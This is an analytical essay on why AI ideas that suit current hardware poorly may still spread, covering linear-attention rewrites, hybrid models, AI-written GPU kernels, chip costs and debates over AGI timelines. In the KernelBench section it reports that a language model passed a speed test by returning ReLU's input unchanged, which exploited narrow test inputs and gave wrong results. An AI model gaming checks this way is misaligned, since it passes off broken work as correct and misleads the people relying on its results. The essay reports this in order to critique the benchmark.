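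Even counting operations doesn't work for a method like the Tsetlin machine, because combining two bits with AND takes much less circuitry than multiplying two numbers. Researchers could compare the energy or chip area each method needs to reach the same accuracy, using chips from the same manufacturing process. The tests on the H100 and the ZCU104 instead compared training times on very different devices. That comparison is useful to someone choosing a machine today, but it is much weaker evidence of which method deserves its own chip.

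## How could an idea that suits no present chip still catch on?

Suppose a new idea needs a tenth as many operations as its rival to reach the same result, but does only 5% as many operations per second on the same hardware. It then takes twice as long as the rival (0.1 / 0.05 = 2). To break even, its supporters need only double its speed, to 10% of the rival's, even though each operation starts out 20 times slower.

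| Speed-up | Speed relative to the rival | Cost relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2 |
| 1.3-fold | 6.5% | 1.5 |
| 2-fold | 10% | 1 |
| 6-fold | 30% | 0.33 |
| 20-fold | 100% | 0.1 |

Doubling the cost would hardly stop anyone from testing the idea. At today's prices, the experiments in the transformer paper would cost about $84 instead of $42. The extra cost matters much more for a $100 million training run. Few companies would switch to a new design that only broke even, because it would be riskier than one their staff already know.

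### Rewriting the calculation as matrix multiplication

The cheapest remedy is usually to find another way to calculate the same thing, which mainly takes researchers' time. Linear attention, the form of attention without the softmax, is a good recent example. An ordinary transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention stores everything in one matrix S of fixed size. For each new token, it adds the product of the token's value v and key k:

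S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)·k(t)ᵀ

The model reads this memory by multiplying it by a query. If two tokens have similar keys, their values pile up and the model confuses them. In 2021 Schmidhuber's group reduced this problem using the delta rule, which first looks up what the memory already holds for the new key and then stores only a correction:

S(t) = S(t−1) + β(t)·(v(t) − S(t−1)·k(t))·k(t)ᵀ

Here β(t) sets the size of the correction. The new models were better at recalling information, but the original program updated the memory one token at a time. MIT CSAIL's *Transforming transformers* explains that the program couldn't use a GPU's parallel hardware, which made large models hard to train.

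Yang, Wang and colleagues solved this in 2024. Each update multiplies the old memory by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and then adds a new term. Multiplying 64 such matrices gives I minus a sum of 64 simple products, which the computer can store as two narrow matrices. It can therefore process 64 tokens with a few matrix multiplications. A passage of 8,192 tokens takes 128 sequential steps instead of 8,192.

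Numerical analysts had known how to combine such matrices since the 1980s. The delta rule's three-year delay therefore ended without a new chip, once somebody applied this algebra to it.

A rewrite can be worthwhile even if it adds arithmetic. If it tripled the operations in the opening example, from 10% to 30% of the rival's, but raised the speed to 60% of the rival's, the idea would take 0.3 / 0.6, or half, of the rival's time.

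### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a gate that lets the model erase old memories quickly. But a fixed-size memory still can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers usually build hybrid models, which combine linear layers with a smaller number of ordinary attention layers.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI built a model that uses linear attention, with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat an identically trained full-attention model on every task tested. It also needed up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. These are the developer's own results, and the speed gain depends on long texts. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context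 Linear Attention* (2026), linear attention processes text faster than ordinary attention only beyond about 8,000 tokens.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more open comparison, made at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 had already trained Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. For the hybrid, the team replaced three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with gated delta-rule layers and kept the training as similar as they could. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 49% fewer. The two models trained at about the same speed, so using fewer tokens also made training cheaper.

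Merrill and his coauthors also project that the hybrid's saving in tokens grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projection is less certain, because their 95% confidence interval for the difference in loss at 10²² FLOP includes zero.

Hybrids also help an unusual idea catch on, because it can replace some of a transformer's layers instead of the whole design. But the method that works best alone may not work best when mixed with attention. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), Gated DeltaNet was the most accurate linear design at 340 million parameters when used alone, but HGRN2 did better when each was mixed with attention.

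Another Chinese company, MiniMax, gave up linear attention for its M2 model after using it in earlier models. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids had matched full attention on the usual tests, but a larger one was clearly worse at problems that required several steps of reasoning. Sun adds that memory speed limits many linear designs even during training. MiniMax had used a simpler form of linear attention without the delta rule, which may explain part of the difference from Moonshot's results. According to VentureBeat, by May 2026 MiniMax was preparing a successor, M3, with a new form of sparse attention.

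Moonshot kept using the delta rule. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter hybrid in which most layers use linear attention. So hybrids can work at very large scale, but without a full-attention version of K3, it is hard to know which design would have done better.

### Writing better kernels

Even a well-designed rewrite can run slowly if its kernels are bad. Ai2's hybrid had this problem after pretraining, when the team used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model had to generate many long answers for this training, which should have favoured the hybrid because its memory use grows more slowly than a transformer's. But Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that the available software had immature kernels for the new layers. The team had to turn off some optimisations to avoid numerical errors, and the hybrid needed more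 compute than the transformer. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model and wrote the article, expected the fixes to take another three to six months.

Sun had listed three features missing from software for linear attention: storing its memory in low precision, reusing the work done on text that several requests share, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes working versions of the last two in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. vLLM's developers had to redesign how it stores past work because K3 overwrites its linear memory at every token. They report that speculative decoding raised K3's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second.

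Some of the remaining work was quick. Moonshot published a kernel for K3's linear layers, and an outside programmer, Shikhar Mishra, improved it for the H100. Within a day, vLLM's developers had tested his changes on newer chips and begun adding them to their own version. When an idea attracts this much help, bad kernels can be fixed in months, but K3 already had a large company behind it.

AI systems can now write some kernels. In KernelBench, the best-known test, a language model must write faster GPU versions of 250 PyTorch programs. Under the usual rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the programs 1.43 times as fast on average, the best result among seven models tested in May 2026.

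In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found two problems with such results. The usual tests run PyTorch in a slow mode, without the GPU's special circuits for matrix multiplication, which programmers can turn on with one setting. Some of the kernels were also wrong. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 "sped up" ReLU 374-fold by returning the input unchanged, which gives the wrong answer for negative numbers. With a fairer baseline and more varied inputs, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's.

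That is less discouraging for a new idea than it sounds. PyTorch's kernels come from years of expert work, and if bad kernels are the reason an idea runs at 5% of its rival's speed, a kernel nearly as good as PyTorch's would make it much faster. But most of the problems in KernelBench are common operations with many published examples, so language models may do worse on an unusual one. Zhang and his coauthors also didn't let the models measure their kernels and try again, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

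In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel for the company's Gemini models 23% faster. This reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about 5% of it. The company also reports that AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention by up to 32.5% and cut weeks of expert work to days. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. All of these figures are Google DeepMind's own claims about a system that it now offers to customers.

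A speedup of about 30% would leave the idea in the opening example needing 50% more chip time than its rival, while a doubling of speed would let it match the rival. But AlphaEvolve's reported gains were for transformers, so the rival is getting faster too. An unusual idea catches up only if its kernels improve more than the rival's, which is most likely if hardly anyone has worked on them.

Kernels for chips other than GPUs may have even more room for improvement. *JAXBench* (Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems write kernels for Google's TPUs. Its 50 problems include parts of Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, and parts of ordinary transformers.

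### Reusing a trained model

A new design also has to compete with models that were very expensive to train. Its supporters can avoid most of that expense by replacing the attention layers of a trained transformer with the new operation, then training the model a little longer. The other layers keep their weights, which hold much of what the model has learned. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) is one of several recent papers about such conversions.

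The start-up Manifest AI used this method in 2025 to make Brumby-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. It started from Alibaba's transformer Qwen3 and replaced the attention with a recurrent layer whose memory has a fixed size. The conversion reportedly cost about $4,000. Manifest AI says that nobody could train such a model from scratch for that price. Training a model this size on 6 trillion tokens, about as many as Olmo 3 used, would cost roughly $530,000 at MIT FutureTech's price for computing.

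At $1.50 an hour, $4,000 pays for about 2,700 hours on an H100, so a university group with four of these chips could do a similar conversion in a month. Conversion is therefore a cheap way to test whether a new design can work in a large model. But it can't show that the design would learn from fewer operations if trained from scratch, which is its supposed advantage in the opening example.

Conversion can also fail. Sun reports that MiniMax tried to turn a trained full-attention model into one in which some of the attention covered only nearby tokens. The results got noticeably worse as texts got longer. MiniMax concluded that the model had learned early in pretraining which parts of its attention should fetch distant information, and that further training could hardly change this. The blogger tscholak describes the converted model as a linear-attention hybrid, but Sun mentions only attention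 to nearby tokens. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against conversions like Brumby, whose layers keep a summary of older text.

### Ideas that need a different chip

Some ideas would gain little from a rewrite, better kernels or a trained transformer. One example is a method that can't use batches. Unless its network is small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory, an H100 runs such a method at no more than about 0.3% of peak speed. Better kernels can't fix this because the chip spends nearly all its time fetching weights. A rival that runs at 40% of peak does about 130 times as many operations per second, so the method would have to use about 1/130 as many operations to break even.

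LSTMs have a similar problem, because even a better kernel must run their steps in order. Researchers could drop the nonlinear function that causes this, as they did in Mamba, but they would then be testing a different idea. Spiking networks also lose their main advantage if programmers turn them into ordinary matrix multiplications.

Converting a transformer could save such methods some training, but the result would still run slowly. Conversion also wouldn't help a method that stores its knowledge in a completely different form, such as the rules in a Tsetlin machine.

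For these ideas, the remaining option is a new chip. In 2020 Hooker put the cost of developing one at $30–80 million. Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they vary a lot. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) repeats figures from the chip company Marvell, in which the cost of a design rises with each new manufacturing process:

| Manufacturing process | Cost of designing a chip |
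|---|---|
| 28 nm | $43 million |
| 7 nm | $249 million |
| 5 nm | $449 million |
| 3 nm | $581 million |
| 2 nm | $724 million |

TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* gives estimates from the consultancy IBS that are broadly consistent with the last row. The estimates include $314 million for software and $154 million for checking the design.

SemiAnalysis considered earlier estimates of this kind far too high. Its analysts had worked with several start-ups that made 7 nm chips for $50–75 million, including software, which is less than a third of Marvell's figure. But in a later article, SemiAnalysis describes companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a new design with no guarantee that it will work. The first version rarely goes into production. Each revision adds months and needs new masks, the stencils used to print the circuits, and a set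 for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. A simple chip on an older process could probably still fall within Hooker's range, while a competitor to NVIDIA's newest chips would cost several times more.

Hooker's estimate of two to three years may also be too short now. Live in the Future, a technology website, estimates that getting a finished 3 nm design through tape-out, the step that sends it to the factory, takes 12 to 18 months. The chip's designer then waits 52 to 78 weeks for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Together, these steps add two to three years to the design work. These figures are rough, and a company might save time by reserving packaging early. A chip with ordinary memory, like Google's first TPU, could avoid the packaging queue.

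Such a chip could still pay for itself quickly. Suppose it costs $500 million to develop and lets the idea in the opening example run as efficiently as its rival does on GPUs. The idea would then cost a tenth as much to run as the rival, so the developer would recover the money after replacing about $560 million of the rival's computing. If GPUs improved by 40% a year during a three-year project, the advantage would shrink from 10-fold to 3.6-fold, and the break-even point would rise to about $690 million. NVIDIA's data-centre customers spent more than that every day in the quarter to October 2026.

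The harder problem is persuading someone to pay for the chip when the only evidence comes from small, slow experiments. In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues advise researchers to write algorithms and software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, partly because this gives chipmakers a market to aim for. They also describe how long such work can take to succeed. Holger Schwenk and colleagues used a neural language model for translation in 2006, but the approach didn't begin to gain support until almost a decade later, when GPUs were much more powerful.

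## If AGI needs a missing idea, how fast would it spread once found?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that a new AI paradigm could be scaled up faster than the transformer was. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". He says that if somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

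According to this argument, the next good idea will spread quickly because past ideas waited mainly for hardware, and the hardware now exists. The history of neural networks only partly supports the claim about past ideas, since researchers also lacked training methods and, at times, interest. Even if hardware had caused every past delay, the next idea might have to wait for something else, or might need far more computing power than anyone has.

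### What a 22-year wait shows

Convolutional networks date from around 1990 and succeeded around 2012, roughly when the hardware they needed became affordable. In between, researchers also had to recognise that the idea deserved serious effort, and somebody had to do the engineering, such as finding training techniques, collecting data and writing software.

If these waits all ran at the same time, the total lag equals the longest of them:

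lag = max(recognition, engineering, hardware)

From a 22-year wait for hardware, we can then conclude only that recognition and engineering took at most 22 years each. If a similar idea appeared today, with the hardware already in place, its lag would be the longer of the waits for recognition and engineering, which might be one year or 21.

The chance of a short lag depends on what you assume about the lengths of those two waits, which nobody could observe. If the waits are independent and each is equally likely to last any time up to 22 years, the chance that both end within x years is (x/22)². The table also shows a more optimistic assumption, in which a wait of one to two years is as likely as a wait of five to ten.

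| Assumption about each of the other waits | Median lag without the hardware wait | Chance of a lag under 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Any length from 0 to 22 years is equally likely | 16 years | 5% |
| Each doubling between 1 and 22 years is equally likely | 9 years | 27% |

The waits might instead have run one after another, for example if nobody bothered with the engineering until fast chips arrived. In that case they add up:

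lag = recognition + engineering + hardware

If hardware accounted for 15 of the 22 years, removing that wait leaves 7. This is the better case for the adoption claim because it assumes nobody made progress on anything else during those 15 years, so a new idea would save all of them.

Neural networks don't fit either formula exactly. By 2009 one affordable graphics card could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in a few weeks, and AlexNet succeeded three years later. A completely new idea could take longer, because it would lack the twenty years of improvements that LeCun and others had made to convolutional networks by 2009. But its supporters would start with good optimisers, software like PyTorch and thousands of experienced researchers, and fast chips would speed up the remaining work.

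Ideas that appeared once computing power was plentiful give more direct evidence. Google was using a transformer in its search engine by 2019, two years after the design appeared, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. The delta rule for linear attention took five years to get from small experiments in 2021 to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. These lags are short by historical standards, but they may understate how long new ideas usually take to spread. Both ideas run well on GPUs, at least after some rewriting, and an idea from 2017 that needs twenty years to succeed can't be counted among the successes yet.

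### A brain-like AI on one graphics card

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a much more sudden change. He argues that language models will never become AGI, however much developers scale or refine them, and that AGI will instead come from a learning algorithm closer to the brain's. Once such an AI does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost everything) within about two years, after 0 to 30 person-years of further research. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027* assumes that language models will need millions of person-years of research to make the same advance.

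Byrnes thinks the roughly 100 million similar units in the cortex, the outer part of the brain, all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, and evolution changed them fairly little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers haven't found.

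He also thinks it would need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the computing power that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²² FLOP. That would cost about $21,000 at the H100 rental price MIT FutureTech used for training Claude Opus in 2026. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which would take two months to do the training.

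Byrnes bases his low estimate of the remaining research partly on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation stops helping near the limits of what people already know. An AI that, like AlphaZero, had to work everything out for itself would stay unimpressive for much longer. He thinks any problem that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from doing work that language models can't do. So by the time people noticed it, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems.

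Byrnes counts his two years from when the new AI first does something impressive, not from when somebody has the idea. Neuroscientists have been proposing theories of the cortex for decades, and he guesses that the new kind of AI is still 5 to 25 years away. Neural networks also seem to have spread quickly if you count from AlexNet's victory in 2012 instead of from 1986, when backpropagation became popular. So his argument supports a sudden final stage, but it doesn't show that the whole process from idea to success would be quick.

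Byrnes does rely on the adoption claim to explain why 2030 might not be too early. Language models took five years to get from their beginnings in 2018 to GPT-4, during which companies had to build huge data centres and train many specialists. Developers of the next kind of AI wouldn't need to wait for either.

When a reader asked whether a brain-like algorithm would need new chips, Byrnes replied that GPUs wouldn't be ideal but would work well enough after some software development. He expects researchers to do that development while they are still working with toy models. The hardware lottery could matter a lot if the algorithm can't learn in batches, because a large network would then run at no more than about 0.3% of an H100's peak speed. At that rate, ten H100s would take 21 years rather than two months to do 2 × 10²² FLOP. Byrnes expects developers to avoid this by training on many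 experiences in parallel. That may be possible, but nobody can check until they have the algorithm.

### Would a worse version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Byrnes's post that somebody would build a less efficient version of such an AI first. To match the best experts, it might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Another comment on the post estimates a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the early version would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would cost about $315 million at MIT FutureTech's price, which a large AI company could afford. Greenblatt expects a system on a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

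If he is right, plentiful hardware would make a new idea useful sooner but also make the change more gradual, because companies could make up for a crude algorithm by spending more. The idea would be much harder to miss than Byrnes expects.

Greenblatt also argued that a simple core can take a long time to develop. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers took many years to develop that core. He thought AlphaZero was weaker evidence than Byrnes suggested. He estimated that such a program needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to play far above the best human player as it does to play at a skilled human level. Earlier chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill.

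He expected developers to add imitation of human data to a brain-like AI to make it useful sooner. Byrnes thought this would probably make the AI worse. When people hear something they don't understand, they ask about it, and he suspected that a reflex to repeat it would interfere with learning.

Another reader suggested that the brain might depend on as many as 20 innovations, each difficult to discover. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, and an AI with only some of them might be useful too. Byrnes answered that such an AI would do nothing impressive that language models couldn't already do. A third reader compared the problem with copying a steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is added. So even though the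 brain evolved gradually, progress in imitating it might not be gradual.

Memory is a problem for Byrnes's claim about a single gaming card. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing each as one byte would take 100 terabytes. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less. Even a trillion connections at two bits each would take 250 gigabytes. Byrnes could be right about the card only if the algorithm needs far fewer stored numbers than the brain has connections. His broader argument would still hold if he were wrong about the card, because 250 gigabytes fits on four H100s and 100 terabytes on about 1,250, fewer than many companies already own.

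Training data could cause a longer delay. One reader pointed out that even a correct copy of the brain's algorithm would need something like a childhood, with adults to imitate and years of varied experience. Byrnes thinks developers could provide enough experience with existing simulated environments and free access to the internet, especially YouTube. He notes that deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language without anyone teaching them one. Still, those children had one another and a physical world to talk about. Developers might also find it hard to speed up some of the experience, such as conversations with people, who take time to answer.

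Greenblatt put only about a 3% chance on a team with fewer than 32 H100s going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group had built powerful AI. Byrnes's central prediction is less extreme, allowing up to two years, so the 3% figure doesn't directly measure how much they disagree about it. Byrnes doesn't defend his estimate of training compute in the post, and much of the rest depends on his own judgement of how the brain works.

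### How much hardware would be enough?

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts that in 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. About ten H100s have that peak speed, and together they rent for $15 an hour. If Kurzweil's estimate is right, researchers have for several years had the hardware to run one brain-like AI but have lacked the algorithm.

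Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) uses a lower estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, close to the peak speed of a single H100. On this point he is surprisingly close to Byrnes. But Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, wanted to predict when AI could do all the work people can do remotely. He argued that AI systems would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains they replaced.

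He estimated that all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, which would equal four million human brains, or one for every 2,000 people in the world. He calculated that after 20 more years of GPU improvement, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP/s, more than ten times the total for all human brains. He therefore put his median date for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, and gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

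Whether enough hardware already exists depends on what it is for. Existing chips may be enough to train and test a brain-like AI. Running four million human-level researchers on them would be an enormous addition to science, but four million would not be enough to do everybody's office work. That limit would matter much less if the new algorithm were far more efficient than the brain.

Erdil also objected to the idea that better software alone could cause a sudden jump. He wrote that most important software innovations seem to need experimental computing power to discover and seem to work only at large scale. A new idea might therefore look poor until somebody tested it at that scale. He still gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

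The Chinchilla correction fits Erdil's claim, but researchers could see the value of an idea like the transformer in small tests. Whether his objection applies therefore depends on which kind of idea is missing.

### How many ideas are missing?

AGI may not need a missing idea. Alexander thinks language models still improve with scale, and that while they do, companies won't need a new paradigm or take the risk of pursuing one. Greenblatt put the chance that AGI would come mainly from scaling up language models at about 65%, assuming it arrives before 2035. If AGI does come that way, the claim about how fast a new idea would spread might never be tested.

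Alexander reports that Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Alexander replies that even a missing idea as important as the transformer could arrive soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a situation that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that it ends within x years is

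x / (x + T)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. An estimate based on that age gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, if dated to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen.

This is a reasonable way to guess when you know almost nothing else, but the answer depends heavily on which past idea you choose. If AGI needed an idea as basic as the neural network, which Alexander dates to the 1950s, the chance within five years would be about 7%. He thinks AGI is unlikely to need an idea that basic, because the brain is itself a neural network.

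The calculation also assumes that the next important idea is the one AGI needs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests otherwise by listing six problems: planning at several levels of detail, learning continually, learning from video, learning from little data, generalising and being reliable. It argues that nobody can say how long these will take, because progress in basic science is hard to predict. Its claim that language models have made no progress on any of them goes too far, since Ai2's hybrid learned as much as an ordinary transformer from 35% fewer tokens. But several separate gaps would take much longer to close than one. If two ideas were missing, and Lindy's law applied to each independently with T equal to nine years, the median wait for both would be 22 years instead of nine. For six ideas it would be 73 years, though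 that is probably too pessimistic because one discovery might solve several of these problems at once.

Byrnes cautions against assuming that people will find a missing idea quickly because there is money in it. He concedes that people rarely overlook very profitable inventions for years, but cites wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also points out that a million-dollar prize hasn't yet led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A simple answer can be hard to find even when it doesn't depend on faster chips.

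The success of language models may also delay recognition of a rival approach. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to get little attention or money until it can do something language models can't, which gets harder as they improve. Alexander thinks that if scaling stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already had, and progress would then resume. A few months might be enough for an idea that other researchers had already developed and tested, but it seems too short for one with only a toy demonstration.

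### MIT FutureTech's three scenarios

The hardware argument can also imply a long wait. MIT FutureTech defines transformative AI as AI that could bring about dramatic and sustained economic growth. It describes three possible futures, which differ in how much more computing power transformative AI needs and who will pay for it.

In the most optimistic scenario, the next breakthrough needs only a few more tenfold increases in computing power, and investors fund them before they see large returns. In the middle scenario, the breakthrough takes longer, but AI earns enough for spending to keep growing as fast as revenue. In the slowest scenario, the breakthrough needs many more tenfold increases and larger models don't earn back what they cost, so companies have to wait decades for chips to become more efficient.

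MIT FutureTech warns that the recent growth in spending can't last without extraordinary returns. If spending kept growing at that rate, by 2040 training a leading model would cost more than the output of the world economy.

The table shows how long it would take in each scenario before a typical large training run could use a thousand times as much computing power, and the times differ greatly. MIT FutureTech uses a growth rate of 4.3-fold a year since 2012, which probably describes training compute rather than spending. The 20% growth in spending is only an illustration.

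| What grows | Growth in compute per run | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 4.3-fold a year | 5 years |
| Spending grows 20% a year, efficiency 40% | 1.7-fold a year | 13 years |
| Efficiency alone grows 40% a year | 1.4-fold a year | 21 years |
| Efficiency alone grows 16% a year | 1.16-fold a year | 47 years |

The last row leaves out the gains from low-precision numbers, which chipmakers can't repeat indefinitely because a number needs at least one bit.

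Nobody knows how much computing power a missing idea will need. If Byrnes is right, a training run will cost thousands of dollars and slower hardware progress will make almost no difference. But a run that needed a thousand times as much computing power as a 2026 language model would cost about $105 billion at present prices. Somebody might pay that for a proven method, but probably not for one that had worked only in small tests. If efficiency grew 40% a year, the price would take 21 years to fall to the $105 million that a 2026 model costs to train, so the idea would have to wait for hardware, as neural networks once did.

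### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction for the next few years |
|---|---|
| No idea is missing | Language models keep improving as companies add computing power |
| Alexander, if an idea is missing | A 25% chance that it arrives within 3–5 years, followed by fast adoption |
| Byrnes | Language models stop short of AGI, and brain-like AI looks unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence |
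| Greenblatt, if there is a new paradigm | It first works in large, expensive runs, perhaps combined with language models |
| Erdil | Growth in AI revenue slows, with a 30% chance of fully automated remote work by 2035 |
| MIT FutureTech | Spending either leads to transformative AI, keeps pace with revenue or slows sharply |

Erdil's forecast for economic growth is later still. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median for US growth above 5% a year at 30 to 35 years away or more.

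NVIDIA's accounts provide a partial check on his forecast. In April 2025 he estimated that AI would have to earn about $20 trillion a year to replace all remote work, and noted that NVIDIA's annualised revenue had been rising steadily by about $20 billion a quarter. Over the year to July 2026, it rose by an average of about $50 billion a quarter. If it kept growing at that year's rate of 106%, it would reach $20 trillion in about five and a half years. Growth is unlikely to stay that high, and chip sales reflect buyers' hopes as much as AI's abilities. But the slowdown he expected hadn't happened by July 2026.

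Byrnes's view is harder to check, because several more years without impressive brain-like AI would fit both his prediction and the view that no such algorithm exists. He also makes a more testable prediction, that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, even after another 25 years of development.
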